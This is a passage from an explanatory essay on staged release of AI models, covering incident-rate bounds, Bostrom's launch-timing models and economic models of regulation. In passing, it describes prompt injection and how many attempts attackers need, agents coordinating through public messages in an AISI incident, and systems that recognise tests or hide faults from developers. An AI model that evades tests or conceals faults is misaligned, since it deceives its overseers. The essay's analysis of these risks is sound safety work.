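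The trial's age therefore matters. It ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. The newest models it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last few weeks. By September 2026, the best score on Epoch's index was 17 points above GPT-5's. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

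A developer that wanted this kind of evidence before release would have to either hold its model back for months or start the trial with an early version, which might be less helpful than the finished model.

### What a small release can rule out

Limited live use shows how a model performs for people using it for their own purposes. Software companies have long released products this way. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft gives new software to its employees first and then to successively larger groups. The early users are mostly volunteers, such as enthusiasts and developers, so the company can miss problems that affect other people. Simply watching measures such as the crash rate reliably detects only changes of around 10% or more.

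Microsoft runs a randomised experiment within each group, comparing people who have the new feature with people who don't. These experiments can often detect changes of less than 1%. AI developers could use the same method to find common problems, such as wrong answers or needless refusals, but rare disasters are much harder to rule out.

Suppose that each use of a model has the same independent chance p of causing a serious incident. The chance of getting through n uses without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

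(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model is used 10,000 times in testing without a serious incident, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses a day would lead to 300,000 serious incidents a day.

| Uses without an incident | Highest plausible rate | Incidents a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
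| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These figures are upper limits. The true rate could be zero, though a clean record alone can't show that. Lowering the limit to one incident a day would take 3 billion clean uses, which is three days of use by everyone and more than any small stage can provide.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every incident. If the developer notices only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(dn), so a developer that catches one incident in ten would need 3 million uses instead of 300,000 for the same limit. The calculation also treats the uses as independent, and many won't be. A thousand nearly identical requests from one hospital provide much less evidence than a thousand requests from different places.

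Developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI's safety report, for example, includes tests built from conversations that its earlier models handled badly. Such tests find problems in far fewer attempts, but OpenAI says their error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also says that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Harms that small stages miss

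The 3/n limit also holds only if later users resemble the early ones. Approved partners have given their names and could lose their contracts, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what a criminal would do with the same model.

Criminals also adapt. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23%. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with about 18 at the old rate. That's a big improvement, but software can easily make 330 attempts. Once one works, the attacker can repeat it and tell others, so the failure rate measured in the test won't hold until the developer fixes the weakness.

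Testers can't easily list in advance everything attackers might try. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it. A tool built six months after release may make a model more dangerous than it was in any test.

Other harms appear only when many people use the same system. If one company uses a hiring model that unfairly rejects certain applicants, they can apply elsewhere. If every company uses it, they may not be able to find work, even though the model makes the same mistakes. Agents can also affect one another. In AISI's July incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left behind. AISI wouldn't have seen this if it had tested only one agent.

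A developer could look for some of these effects by giving access to most of the employers in one town, instead of the same number scattered across a country. It could see whether those employers all turned away the same people. But those people could still avoid the problem by looking for work in the next town, which they couldn't do after a full release.

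## How long should a capable system be held back?

A developer can keep testing a system for as long as it likes, and each extra month may make the system safer. Meanwhile, people who could have benefited from it go without, and some of them die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses a series of mathematical models to weigh the risk of releasing a system too early against the harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

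In the models, full deployment is a single launch that either succeeds or kills everyone. Bostrom accepts that real deployment may be gradual, but expects the same trade-offs to apply. He doesn't distinguish precisely between AGI and superintelligence. He also counts only effects on people alive today, the assumption critics have attacked most.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model offers two choices, launching immediately or never launching. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

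(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%

The general rule also allows for life getting better or worse. Let m0 be the annual death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful launch, so that life expectancy is 1/m0 before and 1/m1 after. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life before and after launch, the limit is again 97%. If life after launch were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If quality were equal but superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

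Bostrom told one critic that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people instead discount the future at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses later in the paper, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life today, and an ordinary remaining lifetime about 18. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk is below about 44%.

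### When to stop waiting

Safety research may reduce the risk over time, so a third option is to launch later. Bostrom cites a simple model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. Binder's planner only wants humanity to survive. Each year there is a chance h that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity, and an aligned superintelligence would end that danger. P is the current chance that a launch would fail, and safety work reduces P at a continuous rate s. (A fall of 10% a year corresponds to s = 0.105, and a fall of 50% to s = 0.69.)

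For each small amount of extra waiting, humanity gains safety at the rate sP and loses its chance of a successful launch at the rate h(1 − P). The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

sP = h(1 − P), which gives P = h/(h + s)

If h is 0.1% a year and P falls by 10% a year, the planner should launch when P reaches about 1%. A government that fears for its own survival might put h at 1%, and would launch at about 9%. Binder therefore reaches the worrying conclusion that sharing safety techniques could lead such a government to launch too early. If a new technique cut P from 12% to 6%, the government would launch, even though humanity would be safer if it waited.

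Bostrom's planner wants to maximise how long people now alive can expect to live, so the ordinary death rate m0 takes the place of h. If p0 is the starting risk, the expected number of remaining years for a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−st))/m1

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the years of life that success would bring. At the best launch time, a little more waiting makes no difference to the total, so the rate of change is zero. Differentiating and simplifying gives

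m1 + sP = m0(1 − P)

On the left are the gains from waiting slightly longer, which are a bit more ordinary life and a safer launch. On the right is the loss from people dying before a launch that would have saved them. Solving for P gives the waiting rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s)

A planner whose starting risk is below this level should launch at once. Otherwise the wait is (1/s) × ln(p0/P), which matches the formula in Bostrom's appendix.

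Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 10% of its current level. Under the rule, the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. About 21% of people die during the wait. But compared with launching immediately, waiting raises each person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to 64%, and raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

| Annual fall in risk | s | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a 50% risk |
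|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 5% | 0.05 | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. Starting from a 50% risk, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. If progress is slower, waiting reduces risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. The wait is also shorter when progress is faster, because the planner waits for a much safer launch but that level of safety is soon reached.

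The formula reproduces the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except for one apparent error. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, but the paper's table lists 14.3 years, which is the correct figure for a starting risk of 80%.

The length of the wait depends heavily on superintelligence nearly abolishing death from ageing, and hardly at all on how long people live after that. One reader objected that the 1,400 years were arbitrary, and that a million years would have produced an immediate launch in nearly every case. But even if people never died after a successful launch, the wait in the example would only fall from 9.4 years to 9.1, because m1 is already tiny compared with m0. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the wait would rise to 19.5 years.

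Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences one at a time. In the example, discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. Making life after launch twice as good shortens it to 6.7. Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns, so people value ten extra years more if they would otherwise have 30 than if they would otherwise have 1,390. That raises the wait to 8.4 years.

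These preferences matter more when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, a planner who doesn't discount launches at once, while one who discounts at 3% waits 29 years. If life after launch is twice as good, the discounting planner also launches at once. People who agree about the danger could therefore still disagree by decades about the launch date. The date also varies between individuals, since the old and the sick have a higher m0 and gain more from an early launch.

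### Why Bostrom would pause late

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate and a system is ready to launch today. Bostrom drops both assumptions in his next model, which divides the time before full deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system capable enough to launch. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before that system is fully deployed. In a staged release, this pause would be a restricted stage.

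Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Researchers in Phase 1 have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. In Phase 2 they can examine the actual system, run it under tight constraints and use its abilities to speed up their work. They would solve the easier problems first, so he divides the phase into four parts, each with slower progress than the one before. In the first of his eight scenarios, a starting risk of 50% would fall as follows.

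| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Annual fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. At 1%, the planner launches immediately. Each pause ends exactly when a part of Phase 2 ends, because safety progress suddenly slows at that point. The pause lengths therefore mostly reflect the lengths Bostrom chose for those parts.

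Bostrom also considers a planner who can speed up Phase 1. Suppose AGI would normally take five years to arrive, the risk starts at 50%, and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until then. The planner would rather have AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This avoids the deaths that would occur during the five-year wait, but it raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, because the planner gives up the safety work of those five years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

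The second half of this advice is easier to defend than the first. If safety work is more productive with the finished system, it makes sense to do some of it before deployment. Rushing to get the system is worthwhile only if the burst of safety progress is large. Suppose there were no burst and risk fell steadily by 10% a year from 50%. Under Bostrom's middle assumptions, the best launch date would be 8.4 years away whether AGI arrived today or in five years, so rushing would gain nothing.

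If the burst comes first and progress then continues at 10% a year, the best wait drops to 4.1 years. The planner still launches at a risk of about 20%, but reaches that level in half the time.

Nobody has measured the size of the burst in safety progress. Bostrom's argument for it is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from plans for one. But if the system can recognise a test, or is better than its developers at hiding faults, researchers may learn less from it than they did from weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this at the point where a system could take over. Someone who agrees with them should expect safety progress to be fastest before that point, and would want a longer Phase 1.

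In the models, people also get no benefits until launch. In a staged release, approved partners could use the system for medical research during the pause, and if this reduced the death rate, fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as Phase 2 begins. In the first scenario, the best pause for a 50% risk rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

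Bostrom doubts that deaths would fall so quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach most of the world. He thinks a sudden change in the death rate is more likely to be a rise, since AI short of superintelligence could help people make weapons or start wars. Doubling the death rate in Phase 2 leaves the 1.3-year pause unchanged and shortens the pause for an 80% risk from 6.3 years to 2.6.

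Several readers wanted Bostrom to estimate how likely longevity medicine is to succeed without superintelligence, and not only work out what would follow if it did. Another suggested cryonics, which means freezing people in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but said that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses cryonics.

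### What tests add to the decision

A planner rarely knows how risky a system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk at the start of Phase 2 is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner considers all seven equally likely, for an average of 50%. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. The planner updates after each result and decides whether to launch or keep waiting.

One test changes the picture a lot. Ignoring any safety progress between tests, a failure makes each possible risk more likely in proportion to r, so the new expected risk is the sum of the squares of the seven risks divided by their sum:

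2.815/3.5 ≈ 80%

After a pass, the planner weights each risk by 1 − r instead:

(3.5 − 2.815)/3.5 ≈ 20%

Two failures in a row raise the expected risk to 88%, and two passes lower it to 12%. One of each brings it back to 50%.

These tests can separate a terrible system from one that might be all right. Bostrom notes that they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, yet under the waiting rule, a difference of that size can determine whether launching is better than waiting.

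The tests are also infrequent. The planner gets a new one each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. In the first scenario, the tests come after about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years and 6 years. If the system fails the third test, the planner waits more than four years for the next one. A real developer could test more often, though repeating the same test on the same system would add less information than a test does in the model.

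The planner can respond to test results, so the best plan is a policy that makes the launch date depend on them. In the first scenario, a system whose true risk is 1% launches after 1.4 years on average, while one whose true risk is 99% launches after 8.9 years. Without tests, the planner has to choose a single launch date regardless of the true risk.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Average risk without tests | Average risk with tests |
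|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Second | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| Fourth | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

In the second scenario, tests make the average launch more dangerous because the planner uses good results to launch about two years sooner, accepting slightly more risk in return for fewer deaths while waiting. Someone who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would use the same results differently. By the planner's own measure, tests improve the outcome in all eight scenarios, though the improvement ranges from almost nothing to 3.6%.

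A pass is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system can fool the test. Suppose that a system with risk r fails with probability r/2 instead of r. A failure still raises the expected risk from 50% to 80%, but a pass lowers it only to about 40%. Developers should find out how often their tests miss a dangerous system before they rely on a pass at a gate.

Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has already announced its launch date may find that hard.

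### Whose lives count, and who gets to choose

Olle Häggström is a mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI. His first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom's timing models give no weight to the enormous number of people who could live in the future, though much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed them. Bostrom says openly that the models leave them out. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for speed while denying that he recommends it, and fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

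In a forum reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse counting only people now alive as a complete moral view. He thinks it could be part of a more complicated view, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments come closer to counting only living people than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on current citizens than on things like nuclear waste. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

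In the model, even a modest concern for future generations can double the wait. One reader proposed that people might give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the worked example, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, this lets the planner wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Binder's planner, who cares only about humanity's survival and sees a 0.1% annual risk from other causes, would wait about 38 years.

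Another reader asked about replacing a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with one that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The two are equal in the simplest model, which only adds up years of life. Most people would find the second monstrous, though the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the second gamble would produce very unequal outcomes. Those are good reasons to distinguish the two, but the model doesn't include them.

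Some readers also questioned the assumption that death is the worst possible result, since people might end up in permanent servitude to an AI or to whoever controls it. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the launch should wait until the risk fell to about 9%, rather than 19%, and the wait in the example would rise to 16 years.

A launch also raises the issue of consent, because it would impose the risk on everyone, whereas a patient can decide whether to have risky surgery. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He doesn't insist on unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but he complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people who are old or ill might answer differently.

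Bostrom does discuss concern for other people. A grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry for hers, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only people now alive, and that he also cares about later generations. Even if everyone's wishes did cancel out, that wouldn't give any one company permission to act on the result. People can use the models to help decide what they want, but they would still need to be asked.

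### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns that his models assume a planner can set the launch date. In practice, governments and companies would have to delay a launch through campaigns, laws or agreements, any of which could do harm. He lists 14 ways a pause, or the attempt to get one, might backfire, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Some risks of a pause come from bad timing or bad design. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. Regulators might create paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer. A pause also leaves people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced. It could also cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another.

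A pause may also fail to cover everyone. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. Governments that sign a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. An exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military, where the public sees less of it and a small group could more easily use it to seize power. Enforcing the pause everywhere might require a powerful system of surveillance and control, which would be dangerous in itself.

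A pause in training new models may also lead to a sudden leap when it ends, if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a two-year pause would lead to a leap of about 30 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The real leap would probably be smaller, since developers learn partly by training large models. But people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

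The campaign can do damage even if it fails. Bostrom worries that people who warn of a catastrophe will lose credibility if none arrives, and that some activists could turn violent. AI companies might unite against safety researchers, and governments might conclude that AI is so important that they must race to develop it. But he accepts that a failed campaign could also lead to more money for safety research.

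One critic called most of this list straw men and argued that a pause in 2026 is much less likely to come too early than one in 2023 would have been. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Many of the items also concern a broad halt to AI development, but a developer needs no treaty or surveillance system to keep its own finished model in a restricted stage for six months. Bostrom finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer uses its own lead to take one, since that pause ends once a rival catches up.

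Bostrom's last worry is that a temporary pause might never end. Even planners who intend to launch could keep finding reasons to wait a little longer. The people in charge are also unlikely to be very old or very ill, so each new group might prefer to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent an endless pause in most cases, but not necessarily if a single developer or an international body controlled the launch date.

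The waiting rule does not lead to endless delay. It sets a fixed level of risk, and the actual risk falls towards that level, so the remaining wait gets shorter each year. One reader had thought that planners who recalculated every year would always find that they should wait a few more. A regulator could likewise fix in advance how safe a system must be to pass a gate, instead of choosing a date and moving it. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could define the standard precisely enough.

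## Should wider use wait until harms are understood?

Bostrom's models treat deployment as a single launch. Economists have studied how widely people should use a technology that spreads gradually while they are still finding out whether it does serious harm. The answer depends mostly on how they find out. There is a good reason to wait if researchers can discover the harm by studying the technology, but they learn nothing by waiting if it appears only with wide use.

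### When time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

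Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive. Each year without a disaster is reassuring, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Let Qn and Qo be the quality of the new and old technologies, gn and go their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which people discount the future. If D is a sector's damage as a multiple of its output and η is the chance that it can't switch back, the sector should switch when

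Qn − Qo > μλη × [Qo/(ρ − go) + (D − 1)Qn/(ρ − gn)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. As μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, more sectors should switch to it, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The formula gives the following dates if no disaster occurs.

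| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 years | 35 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | 9 years | 48 years | 59 years |

Adoption of the faster-improving technology starts sooner but takes longer to spread everywhere. The technology's damage grows along with its abilities, so being stuck with it is much worse. With a discount rate (ρ) of 4%, the term 1/(ρ − gn) rises from about 71 to 500. This result holds only for sectors where the damage would exceed the technology's output. In other sectors, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

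The dates also depend heavily on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If that took two years on average instead of 20, the slower technology could spread to every sector in under 12 years.

The decisive assumption is that people learn at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. In the 2.6% case, the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 9% over 18 years in which no sector uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early use might teach people more, and leave that possibility to later work.

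### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. Adoption in 10% of uses therefore gives a 10% chance of discovering the harm, and full adoption makes discovery certain.

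Suppose first that people can withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. Let b be the benefit of full use in one period, d the damage if the harm is real, and w the weight given to the second period. Full use from the start is best when

μ < (1 + w)b/(d + wb)

If nobody could learn anything, the limit on the probability of harm would be b/d. With a benefit of 100, damage of 300 and equal weight on both periods, learning raises that limit from 33% to 50%. Someone who thinks the harm is 40% likely should therefore use the technology everywhere for one period to find out whether the harm is real, even though they expect a net loss in that period.

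The minus sign in the denominator in the January 2024 manuscript must be a mistake, because with these numbers the formula would imply full use even if the harm were almost certain. The figures here come from solving the model directly.

People should be more careful about adopting the technology if they can't withdraw it. At a 30% chance of harm, the best first step is to adopt it in about 58% of uses instead of all of them. At 35%, the best share is about 46%, although a planner who couldn't learn more would not adopt it at all. At 40%, it's better not to start. The chance to learn therefore reduces initial adoption when the planner is optimistic, but can justify some adoption when the planner is mildly pessimistic.

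Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans points out that AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over time give them new ways to learn. A short laboratory study could miss either effect. Schools may therefore need to use AI to discover the harm, and then be unable to reverse it.

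In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. He doesn't conclude that developers should release everything at once.

### A trial or full use?

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a small trial is better than starting with full use. Using AI for everything it can do brings 100 points of benefit per period, but there is a 40% chance that it also does 300 points of harm per period. People can start with full use, which always reveals any harm by the end of the first period. Or they can start with a trial covering 10% of uses, which reveals any harm with probability r. They then decide whether to expand or withdraw.

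With full use, the expected result in the first period is 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −20. If people can withdraw, they continue in the second period only if AI is harmless, which adds 0.6 × 100 = 60 and brings the total to 40.

The trial has a tenth of the effect, so people lose 2 points in the first period. Expanding if no harm appears gains them 60 points on average from the cases where AI is harmless, but loses them 80(1 − r) points from the cases where the trial missed a real harm. The total over both periods is 80r − 22 points.

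If people can't withdraw, full use loses 20 points in both periods. If a trial reveals the harm, only the original 10% of uses must continue, which lowers the trial's total to 72r − 22. When the trial reveals too little to justify expanding, people withdraw if they can and otherwise stay at 10%.

| Chance that the trial reveals a real harm | Trial, can withdraw | Full use, can withdraw | Trial, can't withdraw | Full use, can't withdraw |
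|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58 | 40 | 50 | −40 |
| 50% | 18 | 40 | 14 | −40 |
| 10% | −2 | 40 | −4 | −40 |

Never using AI scores 0. If people can withdraw, the trial is better than full use only if it reveals a real harm at least 78% of the time. Adding periods doesn't change that threshold, because the first period of full use reveals any harm the trial missed. If people can't withdraw, the trial is always better than full use, but it is better than never using AI only if it reveals a real harm at least 31% of the time.

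Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the trial reveals a real harm half the time. Full use is better if people can withdraw nearly all uses, but the trial is better once more than about 29% of uses are irreversible. If half are irreversible, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the trial scores 16 and full use scores 0.

Studying AI without using it is better still if the study is as likely as the trial to reveal a harm. A study that reveals a real harm half the time scores 20, whether or not people could later withdraw, because nobody is exposed in the first period. Companies buying AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) finds that a pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

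The result also depends on how likely the harm seemed initially. If that probability is 30% instead of 40%, full use has a positive expected value even in the first period. If people can withdraw, full use is then better than the trial, no matter how likely the trial is to reveal a real harm. If they can't, the trial is better only if it reveals a real harm at least 17% of the time.

Reducing the damage has a similar effect. If better defences cut the harm from 300 points to 200, and people can withdraw, full use again beats any trial. Gans argues more generally that when people learn through use, investing in defences makes learning less valuable because it leaves less harm to avoid.

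All of this assumes that people can recover from the harm, so it doesn't apply to a system that could kill everyone. Full use may also fail to reveal a harm that takes years to appear, such as a gradual loss of skills. Gans leaves out power concentration because it isn't clear that either use or laboratory study would help people decide what to do about it.

### When developers are too optimistic

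The discussion so far has assumed that one planner makes all the decisions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that earns money from its model, bears only part of the harm to others, and thinks that harm is less likely than the regulator does. The developer may still run a trial if it is worried enough, and the paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example. But in the paper's analysis, the developer tests on too many people because it gives too little weight to the harm they might suffer, and it may then release a model that should be withdrawn.

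Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve this problem if they agreed with the regulator about the risk and could afford the payments. Suppose the regulator thinks the 300-point harm in the example above is 40% likely, and so expects full use to cause a net loss of 20 points in the first period. A developer that thinks the harm is 10% likely expects to pay only 30 points in damages, so it still expects to gain 70 points from releasing the model to everyone.

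The regulator could instead tax developers before release, based on the harm it expects. But it would have to adjust the tax for each developer's optimism, and developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a staged policy. The regulator either allows immediate release or limits the model to a trial of a set size. After seeing the trial results, it approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know how risky the developer believes the model is, because the same limit applies to optimistic and pessimistic developers. In their analysis, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, but only by the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the developer's estimate is the accurate one, the limit may be too strict.

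The recommendation changed as the assumptions changed. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone, and favoured combining testing with liability when testing was cheap. They later gave more attention to developers who can't pay for all the harm or who disagree about the risk. In that version, they recommended testing with approval but didn't claim that the result would be fully efficient. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) makes the stronger claim for the staged policy.

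In the 2026 version, small trials are also more informative than in Gans's model. A trial with n people produces information with probability (n/N)^a, where N is the number of people needed to make that certain and a is less than 1. If N is the whole population and a is one half, a trial with 1% of people produces information 10% of the time, and one with 10% of people does so 32% of the time. If the invented trial above revealed a real harm that often, it would be only just worth running when people can't withdraw, and still worse than full use when they can.

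When release is irreversible, however, Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, so a trial has no value and the regulator should either allow or forbid full release. This seems too strong. A trial with 10% of users may permanently harm them, but the results can still help the regulator decide about the other 90%.

The developer may also learn things that the regulator doesn't. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator that doesn't even know what the developer might learn, or how quickly. The danger is "weak optimism", in which each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more hopeful, and so it continues when the regulator, given the same information, would stop. A simple tax on development can then lead to extremely bad results. The paper recommends letting the developer work without extra charges up to a hard limit, so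 that it can respond to bad news, and then stopping it there whatever it believes.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for a harm that becomes visible only after both enough use and enough time, so neither a quick launch nor a long wait alone would reveal it. In their model, the regulator caps how far the developer can scale up in each period and revises the cap as it learns more. The developer may scale up less than the cap allows if it discovers a problem first.

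They prove that this policy guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever the developer might learn. When there are finitely many possible levels of technology, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that nobody can ever scale the technology back down. A cap designed for the worst case may also be too strict in an ordinary one. But the policy closely matches a staged release in which the evidence at each gate determines the size of the next stage.

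### Starting with low-stakes uses

AI can also be released one sector of the economy at a time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's slower example, a sector where the damage would equal the sector's output should switch to AI after 18 years, while one where the damage would be five times output should wait 43 years. A government could let companies use AI for advertising and translation first, and for running power grids much later.

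Companies might not choose that order themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax across sectors can delay adoption, but it can't make a profitable, dangerous sector adopt last. They propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely and the others must wait until a set date. As long as companies ignore part of the damage they cause, some version of this policy is better than leaving adoption unregulated.

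The argument for starting with low-stakes sectors is weaker if people learn only through use. Acemoglu and Lensman get the same results when each sector has its own disaster, because in their model people learn about the danger in every sector as time passes. But ten years of writing advertisements with AI might teach people very little about how it would run a power grid. They would get the benefits in advertising early but still need a small, well-protected trial on the grid.

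General-purpose AI models also make sectors hard to separate. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the damage in a sector comes from using AI in that sector. This fits a hospital whose AI misdiagnoses patients, or a bank whose AI unfairly rejects loan applications. A regulator can tell the hospital to wait, and the hospital will probably obey. But a chatbot released to advertising agencies may also be able to write malware, and a criminal outside any high-risk sector can get access to it by posing as an agency.

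Developers can partly deal with misuse by staging the release of abilities instead of staging access by sector. A hosted model could refuse to help ordinary customers with hacking while helping security companies whose identity the developer has checked. This works only as well as the filters and identity checks do, and it fails for open-weight models. Sector rules can still delay AI in hospitals and power grids, but safeguards against misuse have to be in place before people get access to the dangerous ability, whatever sector they say they work in.

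## How have powerful models been released in stages?

The best-known early staged release of a language model was OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all initially withheld strong new models from the public. By then the usual wait had shrunk from months to weeks, and the main worry had moved from fake news to hacking.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

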